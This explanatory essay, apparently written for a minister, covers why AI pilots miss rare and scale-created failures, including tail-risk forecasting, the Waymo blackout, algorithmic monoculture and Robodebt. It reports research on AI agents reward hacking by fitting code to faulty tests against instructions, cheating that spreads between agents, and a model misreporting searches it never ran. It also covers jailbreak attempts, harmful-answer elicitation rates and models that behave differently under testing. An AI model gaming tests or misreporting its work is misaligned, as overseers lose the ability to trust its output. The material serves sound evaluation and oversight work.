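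*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an AI pilot. If reviewers notice only half of the dangerous answers, the limit for 3,000 conversations doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. If nobody read the transcripts and the agency waited for complaints, the rule is of little use, because people who get bad advice often don't know it. Someone who is wrongly told they can't claim a benefit may not discover the mistake for months, if ever.

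The conversations must also be independent. If 300 people held ten conversations each and mostly repeated themselves, the pilot might provide little more evidence than 300 independent conversations, which would raise the limit to 1 in 100. The 508 failed attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat, even if independent, show only that fewer than about 1 in 170 such attempts would succeed. The real limit is probably higher, since some people will have tried several times and few of them are likely to have been skilled attackers.

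AI developers' reports raise the same difficulty. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined claims of zero or near-zero failures and found that one developer counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can simply go into the formula as n. A reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule may not mean there were no failures. A rate of 0.4% rounds to 0%, but would produce 40,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

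### Aim the tests at the dangerous cases

An agency can test for a danger it can already describe more efficiently with conversations written for the purpose than with ordinary ones. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a person who is thinking about suicide. A pilot of 3,000 conversations would probably include none, but the agency could test the assistant on 3,000 realistic conversations of this kind. If the assistant handled them all properly, the agency could infer that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations, and so that failures of this kind occur in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations overall. Reaching the same conclusion from ordinary conversations would take about 30 million of them.

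The saving depends on knowing how common these conversations are and on making the tests realistic. If people in distress turn up ten times as often as the agency assumed, the overall limit rises tenfold.

A good targeted test also has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of harmful requests, and nobody knows which. Passing 520 tests without a failure is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart.

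To illustrate the principle, Kaur then considers a much sharper test with made-up failure rates of 90% for an unsafe system and 10% for a safe one. Passing it once would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. A test that almost every system fails, safe or not, would be useless however clever its attacks were.

### Failures nobody thought to test for

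Targeted tests cannot cover a danger that no one has imagined, but staff can use a pilot's results to estimate how often undiscovered kinds of failure would appear. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Biologists use it to estimate what share of animals belong to species they have not yet recorded. If a pilot of 3,000 conversations turned up 12 kinds of failure, six of them only once, then about 0.2% of further conversations, or one in 500, would at first show a new kind. Over 10 million conversations, that rate would fall as staff discovered more kinds.

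*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. An ordinary confidence limit holds for a sample size chosen in advance. A team that checks the limit every day and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of a lucky result. The paper's limit remains valid however often the team checks. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, it was also tighter than a simple Good–Turing limit that did not adjust for repeated checking.

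Their basic method draws test cases from the same mix as real use, though they extend it to cases where the test mix differs from real use in a known way. The method estimates the chance of meeting any new failure, but not how bad that failure would be.

AI developers can look through far more conversations than a council can. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared forecasts made this way with about 700,000 conversations from after the release. They calculated that their audit could reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000 for the same sample. The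 researchers' figure is more cautious because they assumed that the audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour at once.

A failure just below the threshold could still happen about 286 times in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

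Their forecasts of known failures were good on the whole, with one large miss. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live service. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An agency that replays old enquiries through a new assistant should therefore use the same software that the public will use.

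### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't show that some clean conversations came much closer to failure than others. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times.

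Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that the test itself did not produce. They start with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular query makes the model show a particular behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times, or calculate the chance of one specific answer from the probabilities that the model gives to each next word. The forecast then takes six steps:

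1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, `ψ = −ln(−ln p)`. Higher scores mean greater risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is roughly a 1-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest a 1-in-100 event.
4. Fit a straight line, `ln S = aψ + b`, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
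5. For n queries in real use, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: `ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a`.
6. Convert the score back to a probability: `Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))`.

Q(n) is the forecast for the riskiest query among n. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give a rough argument for expecting this pattern in language models, but their main evidence is that the forecasts often worked.

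In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time and the tenth riskiest 0.1% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, the line here runs through those two points, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces a dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
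| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 26% | Forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 40% | Forecast |

A reviewer who read one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong. But the forecast is that someone using a national service will ask a question that the system answers dangerously 40% of the time.

The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all queries. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, that chance is `1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)`, where Π is the product over all queries. It can be high even when each query carries little risk. Ten million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each would almost certainly produce at least one failure.

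### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get a model to reveal how to make or handle the substance. They used small sets of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were.

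They compared this with a simpler forecast, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses that curve to estimate the extremes. Typical queries therefore determine its predictions for the most dangerous ones.

| Forecast for the dangerous substances | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query: average error | About 47-fold | About 235-fold |
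| Riskiest query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| How often a query passes a danger threshold: average error | About 6-fold | About 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure: average error | About 19-fold | About 330-fold |

These averages are on a logarithmic scale, so a few very bad misses raise them a lot. Despite the 47-fold error, the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average, because most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimates matter most to a minister because they make a dangerous system look safe. The Gumbel method made fewer underestimates, and they were generally smaller, but a third of its forecasts for the riskiest query were still too low.

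It also did better than the baseline when Jones and colleagues asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, give the model more power. When they averaged the answers over sets of ten such questions, the baseline did about as well.

Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with the base models behind some of them. All date from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them. The largest real-use set they checked was at most about a thousand times the size of the test. The last row of the invented example goes further, from 1,000 pilot queries to 10 million, which is a ten-thousandfold jump.

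### Where the forecast breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, that the forecast can be far too low. They tested it on real messages that people had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven open models they tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low.

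They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, which is false if the risk rises faster among the rarest queries. The second is that the test includes the kinds of query that turn out to be most dangerous. Suppose one user in 50,000 pastes in a long medical record and asks what to do. A pilot of 1,000 users would almost certainly contain no such request, so the line would be fitted only to other kinds of query. Drawing the test at random from the right population does not solve this, because a small sample will usually miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its risks become easier to forecast, which does not help an agency that buys a finished model.

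Small changes in wording can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading hatred of foreigners, the worst rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. They could still forecast the riskiest unseen queries well, but they had split the rewordings at random, so the queries used to make the forecast and those used to test it covered much the same requests. Their method for estimating small probabilities also requires access to the model's internal workings, which suppliers of the most capable commercial models do not normally give.

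*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in a different way. It used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The prompts came from a mathematical recipe, so the resulting probabilities apply to prompts generated that way, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. None of these later studies repeats the Jones forecast on a frontier model from 2026.

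Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers draw their queries from a fixed set of instructions and learn nothing from a refusal. A real attacker rewords the query and tries again, so the queries shift towards whatever works. The minister can reasonably use the method for ordinary enquiries if the pilot resembles the national service. For deliberate misuse, its forecast is better treated as a minimum. Frontier models pose a further problem because some behave differently when they detect a test.

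### When a low rate is not low enough

The limit needs to be lower when one failure does more harm. The second column below gives invented figures for how many failures the country would accept in 10 million conversations. Only the minister can settle the real number.

| Failure | What the minister might accept | Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong day for the bin collection | 10,000 cases | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
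| Advice that costs a claimant a month's benefit | 100 cases | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Medical advice that could kill | Less than one expected case | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Working help with a weapon that could kill thousands | A 1% chance of one case | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A pilot of 3,000 conversations with no failures is enough for the bins, and an ambitious agency could manage the second row with automated checking. Ordinary counting would need more trials than any pilot could hold for the third and fourth rows. Targeted tests may make the third feasible, because medical questions are easy to recognise and write.

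They help less with the weapon, because attackers will look for the one wording that the testers missed. A single success could do irreversible harm, so there may be no chance to learn from the first failure and correct it. The most popular models also handle billions of queries a day, so even a proven limit of 1 failure in a billion would allow at least one failure every day.

Kaur compares two systems, one of which fails half as often as the other. If the less safe system's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, Kaur calculates, 100,000 independent trials without a failure would not even double the odds that the tested system is the safer one. For dangers rarer than this, Kaur advises requiring a different kind of evidence instead of larger tests. For a government assistant, that could be proof that the software cannot carry out the harmful action, or that a person must approve it first.

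## Look for failures that wide use creates

The methods for finding rare failures treat each conversation as a separate trial, whose risk doesn't depend on how many other people are using the service. That assumption does not hold for scale-created failures, which wide use itself causes. Just as one car on an empty road will never meet a traffic jam, a pilot will not reveal these failures however long it runs.

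Suppose p(N) is the chance that a single use goes wrong when N people are using the system. A pilot with 1,000 users measures p(1,000). Running the pilot for ten years instead of three months would give the minister a much more precise estimate of p(1,000), and a smaller upper bound from the rule of three. It would not measure p(1,000,000), because the pilot would still have only 1,000 users.

Driverless taxis are a good example. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company blog post from December 2025, mentions more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. Those miles are good evidence about crashes, which usually involve one Waymo car at a time, but they were much poorer evidence about a day when much of the fleet needed help at once.

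### When everyone needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes waits for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars were left waiting at intersections.

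Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, that some signals had failed by noon and that its cars coped for about five hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, and at 5.55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

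The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Only 829 cars were there.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 separate reports about driverless cars on the evening of the blackout, against six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The agency says it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the blackout. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff were too busy to log everything.

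A small fleet could have driven through the same blackout without trouble. In the invented example below, an employee takes one minute to answer a request for help. Each car sends one request per hour of driving on an ordinary day and five per hour in a blackout.

| | Pilot | City-wide service |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20 | 800 |
| Remote staff on duty | 2 | 20 |
| Requests the staff can answer per minute | 2 | 20 |
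| Requests per minute on an ordinary day | 0.3 | 13 |
| Requests per minute in a blackout, if every car keeps moving | 1.7 | 67 |

The pilot and the city-wide service both cope on an ordinary day, but in the blackout only the pilot does, and most of the larger fleet gets stuck. Staff release 20 cars a minute, and each drives for about 12 minutes before it needs to be released again, so only about 240 cars are moving at any time. The other 560 are stopped in the road, each waiting about 28 minutes. Running the pilot for ten more years would not change any of its figures.

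Waymo's real staffing may be quite different. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Some of the stalled cars were also blocking other Waymo cars, so one unanswered request could hold up cars that had not requested help.

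The company says it introduced the confirmation step out of caution during its early deployment, and that the step had worked in smaller outages. Both claims are presumably true. The safeguard was sensible for a small fleet but became a weak point as the fleet grew, and its good results in small outages gave no sign of the problem.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that the cars there ask for confirmation less often. Both changes deal with dark signals, but on 4 July 2026 heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park, after more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks. Some cars ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco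 seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that the manual override for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed. The city's own transit agency also apologised for its service that night, so the cars were only part of the problem.

Regulators have responded more to the general danger than to the December blackout. Rules that California approved in April 2026 require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the state limit fleet size, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some of them carry out an earlier state law, so the blackout did not prompt them all.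 The utilities commission had asked Waymo to explain why its cars stalled, but the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports and has no section on the blackout. The public still depends mainly on Waymo and the city to explain the cause, and each has an interest in the answer.

The longest wait for a human during the busiest few minutes is the sign to watch, because a monthly average hides it. San Francisco had such a sign six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on the hotline over five calls, but got no effective response from Waymo until the mayor sent a text message.

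A government assistant that passes difficult questions to staff has the same bottleneck. The equivalent of a blackout might be the day before a tax deadline, or an hour when the supplier's model stops working and users phone instead. The agency can rehearse for this by sending its staff several times the expected number of referrals in one afternoon and timing the answers.

### The same person refused everywhere

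Suppose five public agencies each wrongly refuse 15% of eligible applicants, and their mistakes are independent. An eligible person who applies to all five has about a 1 in 13,000 chance (0.15⁵) of being refused by all of them. Now suppose all five switch to one model that wrongly refuses only 10%. If each agency gives the model the same information about an applicant, all five will refuse the same people. One in ten eligible people who apply to all five will then get nothing, even though each agency makes fewer mistakes than before.

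A pilot in one agency would show just that errors fell from 15% to 10%. The harm appears only when the other four agencies adopt the model.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than several noisier, independent judges would. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues added the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with the same training data or underlying model tend to fail the same people, even when they are different products built by different organisations.

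Having each agency buy a different model is less of a remedy than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. They left out other questions because two good models will naturally agree on correct answers.

One of their datasets held the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and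 designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, because a question may have one wrong answer that is nearly right, and good models will choose it more often than bad ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But the reason for the agreement makes no difference to the person refused.

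They then simulated hiring, using 20 models to score real CVs against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model drawn at random from the 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and the same job description, they would interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75%. Some of the 20% who got no interview were a poor fit for the jobs, so not all of them were treated unfairly.

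A second simulation, which gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers, points the other way. When all the firms used one model, successful applicants ended up with employers they liked better, because the favourites received many offers, took the best and released the rest. But the firms did worst then, because they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, which made similar mistakes but fewer of them.

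This defence of monoculture depends on a fixed number of places. If a firm wrongly rejects someone, another applicant gets the job. Benefits and licences aren't limited in this way, so when a model wrongly refuses a disabled claimant, nobody else receives the money. The minister should therefore give the first simulation more weight than the second for entitlements, and weigh the two more evenly for school places or public housing.

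The sign is that different agencies make mistakes about the same people more often than chance would explain. If two agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible people and their mistakes are independent, both will refuse 1% of them, so an audit that finds 6% is evidence of a shared failure. To check for this, the agencies have to compare their decisions about the same people, which needs a legal basis and somebody in charge. Checking is easier before purchase, when an official can give the candidate models the same few hundred difficult cases and see whether they fail on the same ones. Kim and colleagues observe that New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but that few studies look at what happens when several firms share one.

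### The officer who used to check

Australia's Robodebt used fixed rules, not machine learning, to find people who seemed to have claimed too much in benefits and to recover the money. According to Services Australia, which now pays benefits, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019.

The government already compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. But benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax office's figure could cover a whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly declares no income while she claims benefits in the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 during the months when she earned nothing.

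Officers used to prevent this mistake by asking the employer for the dates. The department stopped requiring this in November 2016, as Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains. Recipients had to explain the difference themselves through a website, and if they did not, the system could use the yearly average.

Before automation, officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. Afterwards the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the scheme affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. The weekly letters amounted to roughly a fiftyfold increase in volume. Checking each case by hand had also limited the number of cases, so removing that check made the increase possible.

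LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that the scheme went from a limited release of automated notices to more than 20,000 a week in the run-up to Christmas 2016. A limited release can test whether the letters go out and the website works, but it is a poor test of what happens when far more people dispute their debts than the staff can help. The department also did not make full use of that early release. In *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's official complaints investigator, concluded that better planning, system testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems.

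In late 2019 the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The government that took office in 2022 set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents. In July 2023 the Commission concluded that removing people from the process "was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), it also found that officials had rushed the scheme and shown little interest in whether it was legal, and that outside checks, including the Ombudsman's, had been ineffective. Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. That figure comes from a government blaming its predecessor,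 but the court's ruling and the Commission's findings do not depend on it.

The error predates wide use, because averaging was wrong from the first letter and part of the fault was already there in the pilot. According to Computerworld's *Centrelink OCI lacking usability and transparency* (2017), the Ombudsman found that year that the new system did not produce many more discrepancies than the manual process had. But under the manual process, a discrepancy was a reason for an officer to look into the case, and the officer could catch the error. Wide use removed that check, so a discrepancy could become a debt without anyone looking into it.

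Modern AI projects can lose their checks less visibly. Suppose officers in a pilot approve an assistant's draft decisions, and each officer handles 20 a day at 20 minutes each. If each officer in the national service has to handle 200 a day, that leaves two minutes per decision, though the flow chart still shows a human approving every one. Most of the applications in Singapore's testing pilot had a person who could check or correct the output, and for each of them it matters how many outputs that person will see when everyone uses the tool.

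The simplest measures to watch are how many minutes reviewers spend on each draft and what share of the system's drafts they change. If that share falls as the workload rises, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. To find out which, the agency can slip in a few drafts with known mistakes each week and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Applicants, fraudsters and rivals adapt

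People outside a small pilot have little reason to react to it. Suppose a fraudster must do £5,000 worth of work to find a trick that fools an automated benefits check, and each false claim brings in £200. If only ten claims could get through a pilot before somebody noticed, the trick would bring in £2,000, less than the work cost. If 1,000 could get through a national service, it would bring in £200,000 and be worth the effort, even if the software were no easier to fool.

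Adaptation then raises the share of false claims and lowers the share that the check catches. In a hypothetical pilot, 1% of claims are false and the check catches 90% of them, so 10 false claims get through in every 10,000 claims. If wider use and shared advice raise false claims to 3% and cut the catch rate to 60%, 120 get through. An official who multiplied the pilot's loss by the size of the country would underestimate the national loss by a factor of twelve.

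Honest people also change their behavior in response to AI. In the hiring simulations, Kim and colleagues varied how many jobs each person applied for. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all the firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely, because the same model was in effect judging every application. Employers' use of AI therefore changes which strategies are worthwhile for applicants. Applicants' own use of AI matters too. A tool that writes applications in seconds makes it easier to send 30, and an employer that tested its screening software on letters written without AI will receive different ones. The simulations did not include such tools, and Kim and colleagues say that they did not measure the effect of applicants using language models to write their CVs.

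The studies of Uber's fares and Kenya's contract teachers, both outside AI, measured responses of this kind. Drivers took business from one another after fares rose, and hiring contract teachers nationally provoked a union campaign that may have weakened the incentive in their contracts. Neither response could have occurred in a test with a few dozen drivers or schools.

These examples also show that people can adapt to a system without hostile intent. The Uber drivers were doing what the higher fare encouraged. If an easy-to-use complaints tool triples the number of complaints, many of the new ones will be justified, and the agency will still need more people to deal with them.

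An agency can watch for adaptation by thoroughly checking a small random sample of cases by hand every month, whatever the software decided. If the software's accuracy on that sample falls while its recorded approval rate stays the same, people are probably learning how to get past it. A sudden rise in nearly identical applications is another warning, though a popular charity's template letter can cause one too.

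### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. An agency might test one agent on case files, find that it behaves well, and then run hundreds that share a record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether a team behaves like many copies of the single agent.

Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments and published the plan for each in advance. Every agent got a programming problem and a few automated tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer instead of failing the test or reporting it.

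In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' submissions, usually with each one labeled as accepted or not. Most runs used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the figures in this table are for that model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
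| A teammate's cheat, accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

The last row is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on supervision. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they often gave it as their reason. The record also shows them a method that works, which would explain why some copied even a rejected cheat. Both probably contribute, since changing only the label greatly reduced the cheating rate but did not bring it back to 7%.

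Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see six neighbours' previous code, this time without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12%.

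The number of agents alone did not cause this, since 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 that started with an empty record. A large network adds more chances for a first cheat and more agents to see it. If a lone agent cheats 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 256 independent agents does so is 92%. A pilot with a single agent would measure the 1% rate but not how the other 255 agents respond after one cheats.

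Several features of the experiments make 44% an unreliable forecast for a government office. All the tasks were programming problems that nobody could pass honestly, which made cheating unusually tempting. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of supplier may matter more than the size of the network. However, Vaid used the other models as their makers had released them, with no special training to misbehave.

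A warning from an honest agent worked far better before a cheat had been accepted, when 20% cheated, than afterward, when 82% did. The habit also carried over to new problems. Agents that met an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated on a second in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat, even though the second problem's record was empty and only the conversation was the same. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Starting a fresh agent for each case may therefore be a simple precaution.

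An agency can give the same test cases, including a few that cannot be completed within the rules, to agents that have seen colleagues' work and agents that have not. It can then look for a difference in how often the two groups report that a case cannot be completed. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

### Are these ordinary failures made larger?

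A sceptic could say that none of these failures is new. Call centres have always been overloaded at times. On the night of San Francisco's blackout, the emergency line took about 40% more calls than usual, mostly unrelated to driverless cars. Human officials share prejudices, so the same person could be refused everywhere long before models were used. Robodebt's method would have been unlawful even if it had been used for a single letter. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman treats the stalls as a failure of operational management. The cars were built to stop and request help in uncertain cases, and too many did so at the same time.

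Much of this is right, and managers already know some of the remedies, such as putting more people on a hotline. But the sceptic's view can mislead a minister who multiplies the pilot's failure rate by the number of national users and plans for the result. That calculation would have worked for Robodebt's averaging error, if a pilot had counted wrong debts honestly. In the blackout example, it predicts no stalled cars. In the five agencies, it predicts fewer wrong refusals but does not show that they all fall on the same people. A useful test for any risk on the minister's list is whether one person's chance of harm depends on how many others are using the system. If it does not, the pilot's rate will carry over.

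Wide use also makes some failures less likely. Waymo's cars all receive the same improvements, so a lesson from one bad night in San Francisco can reach every city where they drive, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. A large operator can also pay for things that a pilot cannot, such as Waymo's 24-hour incident team. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), an article about a CNN investigation, reports that Waymo's data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. These figures can be true even though CNN found that the cars create other problems for emergency crews.

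Even queues usually become easier to manage as a service grows, because when requests arrive independently, busy moments for some users coincide with quiet ones for others. As a staffing rule of thumb, a service with an average of R requests in progress needs about R + 2√R people. That is 8 people when R is 4, twice the average need, but 440 when R is 400, only 10% more than the average.

The city-wide fleet in the blackout example followed this rule. Its ordinary load was about 13 requests at a time, and it had 20 staff, which is about 13 + 2√13. That is efficient on an ordinary day. But the saving depends on people needing help at different times, so the larger and more efficient the service becomes, the less spare capacity it has, relative to its ordinary load, when everyone needs help at once.

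## Check whether the city's rules carry over

A minister may want to borrow a city's rules instead of its software. Cities seldom measure what a rule achieves, so there is usually no estimated effect to reweight, and the earlier checks help less. A parliament can also copy a rule's text in a few days but still lack the kind of staff who made it work in the city.

### The case for AI localism

Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane coined the term "AI localism" in 2020 for what local authorities do to govern AI. Their Project Syndicate article, *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism*, predicted that cities' policy experiments would "yield lessons for everyone". *AI Localism in Practice*, by Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, makes the case more fully. They wrote it for the GovLab, a research group that Verhulst co-founded and that has collected more than 100 examples.

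Supporters of local AI rules mainly argue that cities are close to the people AI affects. A council that puts cameras in its own streets soon hears from residents who object. Cities can also act sooner. Antibes, in the south of France, has kept an inventory of its algorithms since 2016, and San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, five years before the EU adopted its AI Act.

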